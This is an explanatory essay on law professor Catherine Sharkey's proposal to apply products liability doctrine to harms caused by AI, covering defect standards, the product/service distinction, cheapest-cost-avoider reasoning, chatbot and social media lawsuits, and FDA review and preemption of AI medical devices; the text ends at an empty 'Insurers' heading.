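# Catherine Sharkey's products liability framework for AI harms

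## Who is Catherine Sharkey, and what law does her proposal build on?

Catherine M. Sharkey, a law professor at New York University (NYU), proposes using products liability to decide who should pay for harm caused by artificial intelligence (AI) in the United States. Products liability law holds manufacturers and sellers responsible for injuries from defective products, such as a car with a weak wheel or a drug with a missing warning. Sharkey argues that courts can extend it to AI systems now, while legislators and agencies are still deciding what to do, and that it should stay in place after they write their own rules.

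According to Seton Hall Law's speaker biography, *Catherine Sharkey*, she holds the Segal Family chair in regulatory law and policy at NYU's law school and is a senior fellow of the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies how agencies work. She works mainly on tort law, which lets injured people sue whoever wrongfully injured them, usually for money. Guido Calabresi taught her at Yale and later hired her as a law clerk, according to NYU Law Magazine's *Introducing Catherine Sharkey*. She relies most on an idea from his economic theory of accidents, the "cheapest cost avoider", meaning the party that could have prevented a harm at the lowest cost. In her view, tort law is mainly for preventing accidents, according to NYU Law's *Beyond slip-and-fall*, a profile of three faculty members. Not every tort scholar agrees, and she gave a 2021 article the combative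 subtitle "Preventing Harms, Not Recognizing Wrongs".

Much of her earlier work concerns preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. For example, if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a drug and a patient later sues the maker in state court over a missing warning, the court must decide whether the approval blocks the suit. In 2008 Sharkey proposed the "agency reference model", under which the court should find out what the agency actually reviewed and dismiss the claim only if the agency had already weighed the risk in question. Her AI proposal combines this work with her later writing on how AI is changing the FDA's review of medical devices (2022, with Kevin Fodouop) and on tort law as a stopgap form of regulation in climate litigation (2023).

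Sharkey has also studied how the federal government uses AI. She was one of four lead authors on a report to the Administrative Conference about it. *Government by Algorithm* (Engstrom, Ho and colleagues, 2020) examined the 142 most significant federal departments, agencies and sub-agencies and found that 45% had experimented with AI, though it rated only 12% of the uses as technically sophisticated. These figures predate the spread of chatbots and cover agencies' use of AI, not their regulation of it. Sharkey wrote the chapter on the FDA, which was using AI to analyse reports of harm from drugs already on sale. This work is relevant to her later argument mostly because she had seen a safety agency try to learn about products after approving them.

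### The 2024 proposal

In *A Products Liability Framework for AI*, Sharkey (2024) argues that people injured by AI should be able to sue under products liability while nobody yet knows enough about AI's risks to write good safety rules. The threat of paying damages gives companies a reason to look for dangers and reduce them, and the lawsuits reveal information that regulators can later use to write rules. Once the rules exist, people should still be able to sue over risks that the regulator has not considered. Her model is the treatment of drugs and medical devices, which face both FDA review and lawsuits.

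The essay is about twenty pages long and grew out of a symposium on generative AI at Columbia. Sharkey describes her affirmative case as "a first stab". She reports no data of her own and tests no predictions, but reasons by analogy from drugs, gas drilling, home genetic tests and asbestos. She can make the framework plausible this way, but she cannot measure how many injuries it would prevent or what it would cost. She explained more of the legal background that September for the website Lawfare, and in 2026 she and Kenneth Abraham published an article that rejects a single liability rule for all AI.

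### Negligence, strict liability and three kinds of defect

Most tort claims rest on negligence, the failure to take reasonable care. A driver who hits a cyclist while looking at a phone is negligent. If a careful driver hits the cyclist because a tyre bursts without warning, the driver is not negligent, and the cyclist may get nothing. Under strict liability, the defendant pays even after taking every reasonable precaution. Whether products liability is strict depends on what is wrong with the product, though people often assume it always is.

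Take an electric kettle. One unit in a hundred thousand leaves the factory with a hidden crack in its handle, and the handle snaps when the kettle is full. This is a manufacturing defect, because the unit departs from the maker's own plan. Now suppose that no kettle of this model has a catch on its lid, so that boiling water pours out whenever someone knocks one over. Every unit matches the plan, and the plan itself is the trouble. Lawyers call that a design defect. Or the kettle may be soundly made and sensibly designed but go on venting steam for half a minute after it switches off, and neither the box nor the manual mentions this. The maker has then failed to warn. (It need not tell anyone that boiling water is hot, since the duty covers only risks that are not obvious.)

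Liability is strict for manufacturing defects such as the cracked handle. Open Casebook, an online law textbook, reproduces the standard definition, under which a product can have a manufacturing defect "even though all possible care was exercised". In her later essay *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, Sharkey (2024) gives the usual reasons for this rule: the manufacturer is best placed to test its goods, it can spread the cost of injuries through prices or insurance, and a customer has little hope of proving what went wrong on an assembly line.

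The lid is a harder case, and American courts have used more than one test for it. Under the consumer expectations test, a design is defective if it makes the kettle more dangerous than an ordinary buyer would expect. Critics call this test vague. *The Contemporary Case for Consumer Expectations* (Clune, 2024) defends it but reports that about half the states have abolished or restricted it. The main replacement is the risk-utility test, under which a design is defective if its risks outweigh its benefits. If a catch costs fifty cents and would prevent most scalds, the maker will struggle to defend a lid without one. If the only remedy is a sealed lid that makes the kettle nearly impossible to fill, the maker should win.

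A more demanding version requires the injured person to identify a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced the danger and kept what was useful about the product. This requirement has been contentious, partly because it makes every claimant produce what could otherwise be just one useful piece of evidence, as another textbook, CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, explains. Sharkey writes that few courts have adopted it, though scholars disagree about how many states in effect require it. She says that most courts use some form of risk-utility test for designs and a reasonableness standard for warnings.

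Both standards are close to negligence. A jury that weighs the price of a catch against the scalds it would prevent is doing nearly the same thing as a jury that asks whether a careful engineer would have fitted one. Sharkey calls the design test "negligence-inflected". Even people who write about AI policy for a living commonly confuse this point. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work* opens by correcting an earlier instalment that had put design defects under strict liability.

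A negligence case still differs from a design defect case in that the court examines the company's conduct rather than the product. Sharkey considers the focus on the product an advantage for AI cases, since outsiders can rarely see how a developer works. The advantage may be smaller than it sounds, because she also accepts that claimants could point to a developer's choices in cleaning training data or testing a model, and they would need access to the same hidden practices to do so.

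### From the Buick to the online marketplace

Sharkey's first argument is historical. In *Products Liability in the Digital Age* (2022), she calls products liability a "microcosm" of how judge-made law responds to new risks. She describes its history as a series of technological shocks, each of which led judges to widen liability to prevent harm.

In the nineteenth century, a rule called privity generally limited claims over defective products to people who had a contract with the seller. Donald MacPherson bought a Buick from a dealer and was thrown from the car when a wheel made of bad wood collapsed. Buick argued that it owed a duty of care only to the dealer. In *MacPherson v Buick Motor Co*, Cardozo (1916), writing for New York's highest court, ruled that a manufacturer owes a duty of care to the people it knows will use a product, if the product will predictably endanger "life and limb"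 when negligently made. He wrote that precedents from the age of the stage coach did not fit modern travel. Liability still depended on negligence, and Buick lost because a reasonable inspection could have revealed the bad wood.

The opinion supports Sharkey's account less neatly than the famous line suggests. Cardozo showed at length that New York courts had already extended the rule from mislabelled poison to a painter's scaffold and an exploding coffee urn, so the car hastened a change that was under way. He also acknowledged that courts elsewhere had ruled the other way in cases about cars. The old rule did not disappear at once either. *One Step Forward, Two Steps Back* (Van Detta, 2026) shows that New York's lower appellate courts both helped and hindered the change.

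The next stage came with mass production. A Coca-Cola bottle exploded in the hand of Gladys Escola, a waitress in California. In *Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling Co*, Gibson (1944) upheld her award on ordinary negligence grounds, reasoning that sound bottles do not normally burst if the bottler takes care. Justice Roger Traynor agreed with the result but, alone on the court, wanted to drop the negligence requirement. He wrote that buyers of mass-produced goods could no longer judge for themselves whether a product was sound, and that the law should place responsibility where it would do most to reduce the danger.

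That view became California law nineteen years later, in *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products, Inc.* A piece of wood had flown out of a man's home lathe and hit him in the forehead, and Traynor (1963), this time writing for the whole court, held the manufacturer strictly liable. Two years later the American Law Institute, a private body whose "Restatements" summarise the law without binding any court, put strict liability for defective products into Section 402A of its second Restatement of Torts, with consumer expectations as the test.

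Sharkey stresses prevention, and Traynor's 1944 opinion supports that emphasis. In *Greenman*, though, he described the purpose of liability as making manufacturers bear the cost of injuries, rather than injured people "powerless to protect themselves", which is closer to compensation. Judges have had more than one reason for widening liability, and those reasons may lead to different conclusions about AI.

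According to Sharkey, Section 402A had suited cases about exploding bottles, but after 1965 claimants increasingly challenged designs and warnings, where strict liability was harder to justify, and courts moved to a risk-utility test. In 1998, the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts* replaced Section 402A with separate standards for the three kinds of defect and adopted the reasonable alternative design test for design claims. With these changes, the doctrine adapted again and moved back towards negligence.

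The latest stage before AI is online shopping. Amazon can sell, store and deliver another firm's goods without owning them, so it may not count as a traditional "seller". Sharkey praises *Loomis v. Amazon.com*, in which a California appeals court let a woman burned by a hoverboard pursue her claims against Amazon, and a concurring judge pointed to the company's ability to reduce accidents cheaply. Other courts have rejected such claims. In July 2026, *Platform Liability Is Expanding* (Etemad and Kilger, 2026) described the law as still unsettled in many states, but moving towards liability.

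Judges have changed who may sue, whom they may sue and what they must prove, often without waiting for a legislature. This history is a fair answer to the claim that a new technology must need a new body of law, but it is much weaker evidence that products liability doctrine will fit AI. The changes took decades, and the landmark cases all involved bodily injury from a physical object. Sharkey concedes in a footnote that the algorithmic harms most discussed at the Columbia symposium, such as damage to reputation, are not classic products liability harms.

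Her NYU colleague Mark Geistfeld, who leads the American Law Institute's project on civil liability for AI, sees a mismatch between AI and the defect categories of the Third Restatement (1998), even where the injury is physical. The Restatement's drafters defined a manufacturing defect as a departure from the intended design. An airbag has a definite trigger, so if it works to specification and the passenger is still hurt, it has not departed from its design. But if a developer codes a safety measure as a goal, such as "do not crash", every crash departs from the design, and the developer is strictly liable however good the system was. Geistfeld (2026), in *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, calls this a "perfection tax" on safety measures. He also disputes the common belief that Section 402A was written for manufacturing defects, and would return to what he takes to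 be its original idea, a product that malfunctions in a way consumers would not expect. That is still products liability, so his objection is compatible with Sharkey's general approach, but it suggests that courts could not apply the 1998 categories to AI unchanged.

### Rules before harm, lawsuits after it

Lawyers distinguish ex ante regulation, which applies before anyone is hurt, from ex post liability, which courts impose afterwards. An agency regulating kettles ex ante might require a catch on every lid before a kettle can be sold. Under ex post liability, the maker can sell kettles without a catch, and a court decides after someone is scalded whether the missing catch was a defect. The agency uses aggregate data to make rules that cover everyone, while the court hears one dispute at a time, and only if an injured person thinks it worth suing.

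Liability can still influence what companies do before an injury occurs. A firm that expects to pay for injuries has reason to test and redesign its product, at least up to the point where a further precaution would cost more than the harm it prevents. This works only if the firm foresees the danger and believes a claim would succeed.

Regulators and courts also need different information before they act. An agency that regulates too early may ban something useful or require the wrong safeguard, but the public bears the risk while it waits. A court can start with the facts of a single injury, but someone has to be injured first. Sharkey expects the best long-run arrangement for AI to combine regulation and liability, as American law already does for drugs. When she wrote in 2024, ex ante regulation of AI was largely missing, and she wanted to rely on lawsuits until it was in place.

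## Is an AI system a product, and who should pay when it causes harm?

To win a products liability claim, an injured person must first show that a product caused the harm. If a court decides that a chatbot is a service, it will dismiss a design defect claim no matter how bad the design was. The injured person can still sue for ordinary negligence.

Judges drew the line between products and services largely to protect professionals. According to Sharkey, courts that had recently adopted strict liability did not want to impose it on people who sell skill and advice, so doctors, accountants and architects remained liable only for carelessness or deliberate wrongs. One California court described a product as a physical article with objectively measurable defects, and a service as a human performance judged by what was reasonable in the circumstances. Software fits neither description well. Courts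 tended to treat it as a service because it is intangible and programmers wrote much of the early software to order for a single business. But a finished program does not have to be redone for each customer, as a surgeon's operation does.

### Mushroom guides, flight charts and chatbots

*Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991) best shows the trouble with defining a product as a physical article. Two people became severely ill after eating mushrooms they had picked with the help of *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*, and they sued its publisher. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, rejected their products liability claim. It had to explain why earlier courts had treated aeronautical charts as products, although a chart, like a book, is information on paper. The court reasoned that a pilot uses a chart directly, as a tool, whereas the mushroom guide was more like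 a book about how to use a chart, and so was "pure thought and expression". Later courts rejected similar claims over travel guides, nursing textbooks and diet books.

Sharkey calls the distinction between a chart and a book about charts hair-splitting. She mentions an AI system that put someone in hospital by misidentifying a poisonous mushroom, and asks which of the two its output was. An app that labels a photographed mushroom "edible" seems close to a chart, while a chatbot that explains how to tell two species apart seems closer to the book. One program can do both in the same conversation, and a mistake in either can make someone just as ill.

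Sharkey would have courts ask whether the reasons for products liability apply, above all whether the thing is mass-produced and could cause widespread harm. The Third Restatement allows judges to consider those reasons when the definition of a product gives no clear answer, and some already have. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, held that navigation charts were products because they reached the user without "individual tailoring". A federal court in Hawaii refused to treat scuba lessons as a product, partly because the operator sold them to a small group of customers on one island. An Ohio court held that a swimming pool was not a product, although it is tangible, because the contractor had built only one and could not spread the cost of an injury over many buyers.

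On this test a general chatbot such as ChatGPT is a product. Conversations differ, but OpenAI markets the same underlying system to everyone, so one flaw can reach millions of people. Sharkey contrasts it with a model that a developer has trained further on one law firm's past work, so that it drafts documents in the firm's style. That may be closer to a service. The contrast becomes less clear if the law firm's model is an adapted version of a mass-market one, as it probably would be. Sharkey also argues that the developer of an underlying model can be liable for supplying a defective component, so a court might have to separate a fault in the base model from a fault in the tailoring. (Most harm from bad legal drafting would be financial anyway, while products liability typically covers physical injury and property damage.)

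Her test is also hard to reconcile with *Winter* itself. Publishers mass-produce books, and errors in a mushroom guide can lead to poisoning wherever people read it. If scale were enough, the guide would be a product, and so might a newspaper's health column. There must be another reason to exclude books, presumably the protection of free speech, and a chatbot's developer can invoke that too.

### The cheapest cost avoider

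Even if a chatbot is a product, courts still have to decide who should pay when its user also contributed to the harm. Sharkey draws on Calabresi's argument in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should minimise the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. One way is to make whoever can prevent an accident most cheaply pay for it. Sharkey would have courts ask whether the developer or the user was in the better position to prevent the harm, without trying to attribute each output to one of them. She thinks this avoids the difficulty of finding out why a model produced a given answer.

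In a hypothetical example, a chatbot with a million users sometimes gives wrong drug doses, causing $5 million in injuries a year. The developer could prevent them with a safeguard that costs $2 million a year. Users could also prevent them by checking the doses elsewhere, but this would cost $10 each in time and trouble, or $10 million altogether, twice the cost of the injuries. The developer is therefore the cheapest cost avoider. If it has to pay for the injuries, it will spend $2 million on the safeguard to avoid paying $5 million.

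If checking took a few seconds and cost each user 50 cents, or $500,000 in total, users would be the cheapest cost avoiders. Now suppose that checking still costs $10 million but the safeguard costs $6 million. The developer is still the cheapest cost avoider, but the safeguard costs more than the $5 million in harm. Under strict liability, the developer would pay the $5 million and leave the chatbot unchanged. Under a risk-utility test, it would probably pay nothing, because the safeguard was not worth its price. A court that has identified the cheapest cost avoider therefore still has to decide which standard of liability to use.

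It is unclear how a court would get such figures. The developer's records might show what a safeguard would cost, and claimants can demand those records before trial. The $5 million is much harder to estimate, because many injuries go unreported and someone has to work out how many the safeguard would have prevented and how many harmless questions it would have blocked. The $10 is an average over very different people, since a pharmacist can check a dose in seconds and a frightened parent may not manage it at all. The court would have only one injured person before it and would rely on rival experts to estimate the effects on everyone else.

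Still, a court only has to rank the two parties by what it would cost each to prevent the harm. In the original example, if the developer's safeguard cost twice the estimate and checking cost half, the developer's cost would still be lower, at $4 million against $5 million. Rough evidence is enough when the gap is that wide, but when it is narrower, judges are likely to fall back on the simpler question of who knew more about the danger.

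### Turbines and asbestos

Sharkey's main analogy for harms to which users contribute is *Air & Liquid Systems Corp. v. DeVries* (2019), a U.S. Supreme Court case about asbestos on Navy ships. Two veterans had developed cancer after exposure to asbestos on ships with turbines, pumps and blowers that needed it to work as intended. The manufacturers had delivered much of this equipment as "bare metal", and the Navy had added the asbestos later. The asbestos suppliers had gone bankrupt, and the families apparently believed that the Navy was immune, so they sued the equipment makers for failing to warn.

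The equipment makers argued that they owed no warning about parts they had neither made nor installed. The lower appeals court had required a warning wherever a manufacturer could foresee that someone would add a dangerous part. Six justices took a position in between. They held that a manufacturer must warn if its product requires the part, it knows or has reason to know that the combination is likely to be dangerous in its intended use, and it has no reason to believe that users will realise this. The majority reasoned that the equipment maker will often be in a better position to warn than the parts maker, because it knows what the finished product will be.

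The majority cited Calabresi for this point, and so did Justice Neil Gorsuch, who reached the opposite conclusion in a dissent joined by two colleagues. He argued that the asbestos makers could warn about the asbestos most cheaply, and that sharing the duty with others would weaken their incentive to do so. He asked whether a seller of hot dog buns would have to warn about processed meat. Sharkey takes the agreement on method as a sign that courts have a well-established way to decide such cases, but she accepts that they may disagree about how to apply it. That is a large concession, since nine judges applying the same theory to the same facts split six to three on who the cheapest cost avoider was.

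The decision is also narrower than Sharkey's use of it. She writes that a manufacturer can be liable for what another company, or even an end user, later does with its product if it had reason to know this would happen. That is close to the foreseeability rule, which all nine justices rejected. The majority called its rule "tightly cabined." Courts have a special concern for sailors in maritime cases, and the majority declined to say what the law should be in other cases. The Court was making federal maritime law, although Sharkey's 2024 essay describes it as confronting state tort law. It did not find the manufacturers liable, but sent the case back so the trial court could apply the new test.

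An ordinary prompt fits the rule in *DeVries* fairly well. The U.S. Supreme Court treated a product as requiring a part if the product would be useless without it, and a chatbot is useless without prompts. If a developer knows that long conversations with distressed people tend to become dangerous, and users don't know this, the Court's reasoning supports a duty to warn those users.

Deliberate misuse is different. Sharkey's example is an image generator that people train further on child sexual abuse material and use to make deepfakes of minors. The generator works without that material, and making deepfakes of children is not its intended use. A warning would be pointless, because users would already know what they were doing and the victims would never see it. Sharkey suggests that the manufacturer might have a duty to build safeguards. She may well be right, but *DeVries* was only about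 warnings.

### Two cases against Lyft

Two cases about Lyft, the ride-hailing company, support Sharkey's argument more strongly. A Lyft driver hit Theresa Brookes in a pedestrian crossing in Florida, and she claimed that the app was defective because its design made drivers look at their phones. In September 2022 a trial judge refused to throw out her claim. According to *Landmark Order Issued in Lyft Litigation*, published by RDCY, the law firm that represented Brookes, the judge found evidence that Lyft had designed the app "in a manner that promoted distracted driving". Sharkey emphasises another part of the order, where the judge treated the app as a product because Lyft was best placed to control the risk. She sees this as a court already looking for the cheapest cost avoider.

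*Brookes v. Lyft* was a Florida trial judge's pretrial order, which no other court has to follow, but at least one has. In the Missouri Court of Appeals' *Ameer v. Lyft, Inc.* (2025), a mother alleged that minors had ordered a ride under a false name and that one of them had shot her son, the driver, during a carjacking. She argued that Lyft should have verified its passengers' identities. The court decided that the app had features of both a product and a service, adopted the reasoning about control in *Brookes*, and revived her claims, though at that stage it had to assume her allegations were true. Even so, *Ameer* is a better precedent than *DeVries* for harm from misuse, because the alleged defect was the lack of a safeguard against deliberate abuse of the app.

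Such claims may now be less likely to succeed in Florida. In 2026 an appeals court there read a 2020 statute as giving ride-hailing companies very broad immunity, according to Claims Journal's *Florida Court Says 2020 Law Gives 'Very Broad' Liability Immunity* (2026). The immunity covers cases in which the company would be liable only because of its connection with the driver.

Sharkey suggests that courts could avoid the argument over whether AI is a product or a service altogether by identifying the cheapest cost avoider, the party that could prevent the harm at the lowest cost. This seems to go too far, because a surgeon is usually the cheapest cost avoider for surgical mistakes, and surgery is still a service. She needs the mass-production test to exclude surgery from products liability.

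### Section 230 and the worry of Google's lawyer

Online platforms have another defence, whether or not they are products. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, generally protects them from liability for what their users post. Claimants have tried to get around it by suing over a platform's design.

In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), parents whose sons had died in a high-speed car crash blamed a Snapchat filter that displayed the user's speed. The Ninth Circuit allowed their negligent design claim to proceed. The court called Snap's duty to make its product reasonably safe "fully independent" of anything it does to monitor or publish what users post, as quoted in Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers. The appeal was about immunity, so the court did not have to decide whether an app is a product for strict liability purposes.

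Two years later, *Gonzalez v. Google* reached the Supreme Court. The family of Nohemi Gonzalez, a student who died in the 2015 attacks in Paris, argued that YouTube's algorithm had recommended terrorist videos and that Section 230 should not protect those recommendations. The justices declined to decide that question. For Sharkey, the most telling moment was an exchange near the end of the oral argument, when Google's lawyer, Lisa Blatt, said that defamation did not worry her and added, "I'm worried for a products liability claim". Sharkey connects this with a surge in litigation. Between 2016 and March 2023, claimants filed 186 federal product complaints against major social media platforms, 179 of them in the final twelve months.

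The remark shows where Google thought it was exposed to liability. Blatt went on to argue that such claims arise from publishing and that Section 230 should therefore cover them, so the remark was not a concession that they should succeed. Section 230 immunity will probably matter less for chatbots, because the developer's own model composes the answers.

### What courts have decided about social media and chatbots

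Most of the rulings so far are on motions to dismiss, in which the judge assumes the allegations are true and decides only whether the law allows such a claim. These rulings do not establish that a product was defective or that it hurt anyone.

In 2023, two courts in California reached different conclusions about whether products liability applies to social media. A federal judge overseeing a large group of cases asked whether each feature of the platforms resembled a physical object or was more like ideas and expression. The judge let claims over missing parental controls and screen-time limits proceed. In the Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Social Media Cases*, Judge Carolyn Kuhl ruled that the platforms were not products. By Sharkey's account, Kuhl reasoned that products liability assumes "a static thing", whereas each user experiences a platform differently. Sharkey likes the result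 of one ruling but objects to the method in both, because both judges compared the platforms with tangible goods.

Kuhl also presided over the trial that produced the best-known verdict. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and YouTube liable to a 20-year-old woman, identified as K.G.M., who said that features such as infinite scroll had left her anxious and depressed. The jury awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, and held Meta responsible for 70%, according to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026). Both companies planned to appeal. Sharkey told The New York Times that the implications of this verdict and one against Meta in New Mexico the day before were "very, very big". She also said that the digital era requires new definitions of products based on who has "superior information" to prevent injuries.

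That is what she thinks the law should be, but Kuhl's court had not adopted it. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*, which favours extending products liability to social media, notes that the court refused to do so and that K.G.M. won on negligence. The New Mexico jury found that Meta had broken state law by failing to protect users from child predators, according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *Meta and YouTube found negligent in landmark social media addiction case* (2026). The verdicts show that juries will blame a platform's design for psychological harm. They also indicate that claimants can win without persuading a court that the platform is a product, which makes Sharkey's definition look less necessary than she suggests.

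The leading chatbot ruling is more favourable to Sharkey's framework. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the maker of Character.AI, after her teenage son Sewell Setzer died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed her claim of strict liability for defective design to proceed and rejected the argument that software can never be a product. The judge distinguished defects in the app from "ideas or expressions within the app" (quoted in Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*). This distinction could let courts treat apps as products without rejecting *Winter*. For example, a missing age check is a design feature, while a chatbot's opinion is closer to the contents of a book. The line will be hard to draw when the alleged defect is the way the chatbot talks.

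The defendants had also argued that the output of the chatbot, which ran on a large language model (LLM), was protected speech. The judge replied that they had not explained "why words strung together by an LLM are speech", Futurism reported. In July 2025 the judge refused to allow an early appeal, according to the National Law Review, and in January 2026 the parties agreed to settle. No jury considered whether the design was defective, and no appeals court reviewed the judge's reasoning.

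No court appears to have ruled yet on whether ChatGPT is a product. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to pause a suit over the chatbot's alleged role in two deaths (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026). The suit includes strict liability claims, but the ruling was about whether it could run alongside a similar case in state court. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes thirteen more complaints filed over two days in October, eight of them by state attorneys general. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety, and a court could rule on that accusation without deciding whether ChatGPT is a product.

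Another pending case also raises the question of misuse. A woman has sued OpenAI in federal court in Florida, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company has asked the judge to dismiss the suit, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting.

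## Can lawsuits regulate AI while agencies work out their rules?

The people suing OpenAI and Character Technologies want compensation for particular deaths and injuries. Sharkey also values such suits because they bring out facts about risk. She describes a "feedback loop" between tort law and regulation, using prescription drugs as her model.

A company tests a new drug on a few thousand people, and the FDA approves it. Millions then take it, and some suffer a side effect that the trials missed. One patient sues over the missing warning. Her lawyers obtain the company's internal records and hire experts, who conclude that the drug probably caused the harm. The company then has reason to take this evidence to the FDA before more patients sue, and the FDA can require a new warning, which benefits later patients whether or not the first one wins.

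The threat of a lawsuit may be enough to make a drug company look for side effects itself. In her September 2024 essay, Sharkey quotes the Supreme Court's remark that the FDA "has limited resources to monitor the 11,000 drugs on the market", while manufacturers know far more about their own products. She would apply the same reasoning to AI. The Third Restatement includes a duty to warn customers after a sale if the seller knows, or reasonably should know, of a substantial risk. If that duty applied to AI, a developer that tested a model before release still could not ignore what happens once the public starts using it.

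Car recalls provide some evidence that the loop works. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan 2026) cites a study by Conor Dwyer Reynolds, who found that private lawyers had a direct role in starting recalls. Reynolds attributed this partly to the risk-utility test, under which claimants have to hire an engineer to examine the design closely. Sharkey expects courts to use that test for AI designs, so the finding supports her argument. But unlike chatbot developers, carmakers answer to a federal agency that can investigate defects and require recalls.

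### Fracking and 23andMe

Sharkey uses "transitional period" for the time when people know a technology is risky but regulators cannot yet write good rules for it. She quotes Robert Califf, then FDA commissioner, who said in 2023 that large language models had "got to be regulated" but that even the leading companies had no good suggestions for how.

Her historical example is fracking, in which energy companies pump fluid into shale at high pressure to release oil and gas. At first nobody knew how badly it might contaminate groundwater or affect people's health, so early rules could easily have been wrong. Sharkey argues that liability lets companies experiment with ways to reduce the risk, while the people they harm sue. Regulators can later turn the best methods into general rules.

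Thomas Merrill, a law professor who has written about fracking, drew a stronger conclusion at the Columbia symposium. He contrasted the American approach to new technology, "try first, apologize later", with a European preference for regulating first. Europe's worries kept it from fracking, but many of the feared harms never appeared in America, and he judged that the American approach had proved better. His judgment relies heavily on hindsight. If fracking had ruined groundwater across several states, the same policy would look reckless. The example is also weak evidence about lawsuits, because it needs a fracking suit that produced the evidence for a better rule, and Sharkey does not identify one.

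Sharkey uses the genetic testing company 23andMe to show the danger of waiting too long. The company says it began talking to the FDA about its home tests in 2008. The FDA told it in 2010 that the tests were medical devices and needed approval, ordered it to stop marketing them in 2013, and let them back on the market in 2017. By then 23andMe had built up a large private database of genetic information, which she thinks gave it an advantage over later competitors. She sees a parallel with AI developers, who also need a lot of data.

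Lawsuits probably would not have helped, because a customer who receives an accurate test result has no injury to sue over, however large the company's database becomes. The example is a good argument for involving a regulator early, but it also shows that a transitional period can have lasting effects that products liability does not cover.

### How the FDA reviews AI devices

Sharkey starts with medical devices partly because the FDA already regulates medical software as a device, and so as a product. A device can reach the market by three main routes. Premarket approval is for high-risk devices and requires the manufacturer to provide evidence, often from clinical trials, that the device is safe and effective. The 510(k) route usually requires no new trials, but the manufacturer must show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The De Novo route is for new kinds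 of device with low to moderate risk.

Sharkey uses the FDA's October 2023 list, which contained 692 AI devices. By September 2026 the list had grown to 1,614, according to *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026). Of these, 1,553 came through the 510(k) route, 40 through De Novo and 21 through premarket approval. None used generative AI. Most reached the market with little evidence of how they affect patients. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) searched trial registers and journals and found only three devices that researchers had evaluated on outcomes such as deaths or readmissions.

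The first AI devices the FDA approved had "locked" algorithms, which do not change with use. A manufacturer that wanted to alter one would probably need further approval. An adaptive algorithm keeps learning from new data, so the device in use may differ from the one the FDA reviewed. The FDA's solution is the predetermined change control plan, in which the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test and introduce them, and their likely benefits and risks. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

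When Sharkey wrote, the FDA had published only draft guidance on these plans. It issued a final version in December 2024 that was largely consistent with the draft, according to King & Spalding's *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance* (2024). The current version, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), applies to all three routes.

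A plan covers only the changes the manufacturer thought of, so it does not help much when a device fails in a way nobody expected. This is one reason Sharkey wants the FDA to shift its emphasis and resources from premarket approval to postmarket surveillance, the monitoring of products already on sale. Six months later, in her Lawfare essay, she called for "stringent" premarket review of AI combined with lawsuits afterwards.

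These positions are compatible if Sharkey means that dangerous products should still have to pass a strict test before sale, and that the agency should do much more after it. But an agency with a fixed budget would have to cut review before sale to do more afterward, and she does not say which products should get a lighter review. For medical devices, the strictest review also currently blocks most of the lawsuits she wants to combine it with.

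### When FDA approval blocks a lawsuit

In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court ruled that federal law preempts most products liability claims over devices with full premarket approval. Claims over 510(k) devices can usually go ahead. Congress had passed an express preemption provision for medical devices in 1976, but not for drugs. Sharkey emphasises that the Court also considered how thorough the FDA's review was. Full approval took an average of 1,200 hours of work, compared with 20 for a 510(k) review. Full approval also assesses whether a device is safe and effective, while 510(k) clearance assesses whether it is equivalent to an older one.

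The FDA cleared about 96% of the AI devices on its list through the 510(k) process, so most of their manufacturers cannot rely on *Riegel*. *Riegel* protects the makers of the few devices that the FDA considers most dangerous.

Suppose a company sells an AI scanner that looks for lung cancer. The company tested it on thousands of people, but none had lungs scarred by tuberculosis, and it misses half of all tumours in people with such scars. A woman with scarred lungs is diagnosed with cancer a year late and sues. Current law generally allows her claim if the scanner came through the 510(k) route, but *Riegel* probably blocks it if the scanner had full premarket approval, even though the FDA never considered patients like her.

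Under Sharkey's agency reference model, the court would find that the FDA had seen no data on scarred lungs and would let the woman's claim proceed. If the FDA had seen the poor results and approved the scanner anyway with a warning to doctors, the court would dismiss her claim, because a jury would be repeating a judgement the agency had already made. The model also gives the company a reason to report problems it discovers later. It can use an FDA decision that no change is necessary as a defence only if it has given the agency the new evidence.

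Courts do not have to follow this proposal, and Sharkey does not apply it consistently herself. In her 2024 essay she writes that full approval of a high-risk AI device "would preempt products liability claims", with no exception for risks the FDA overlooked. Judges would also have to decide how narrowly to define a risk. The company would argue that the FDA had already weighed the risk of missed tumours, since it knew the scanner missed some. The woman would reply that the agency had not weighed the risk to people with scarred lungs. Courts would probably hear this argument often, since Lunde found that most studies of AI devices used small groups of similar patients and did little subgroup analysis.

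*Riegel* also matters for AI because Congress could override state AI laws. Products liability is mostly state law, and the Court in *Riegel* read a ban on additional state "requirements" for medical devices as including duties imposed by tort law. If Congress used similar wording for AI, it might block many lawsuits without mentioning them. To protect Sharkey's approach, Congress would need to preserve tort claims expressly.

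### Insurers

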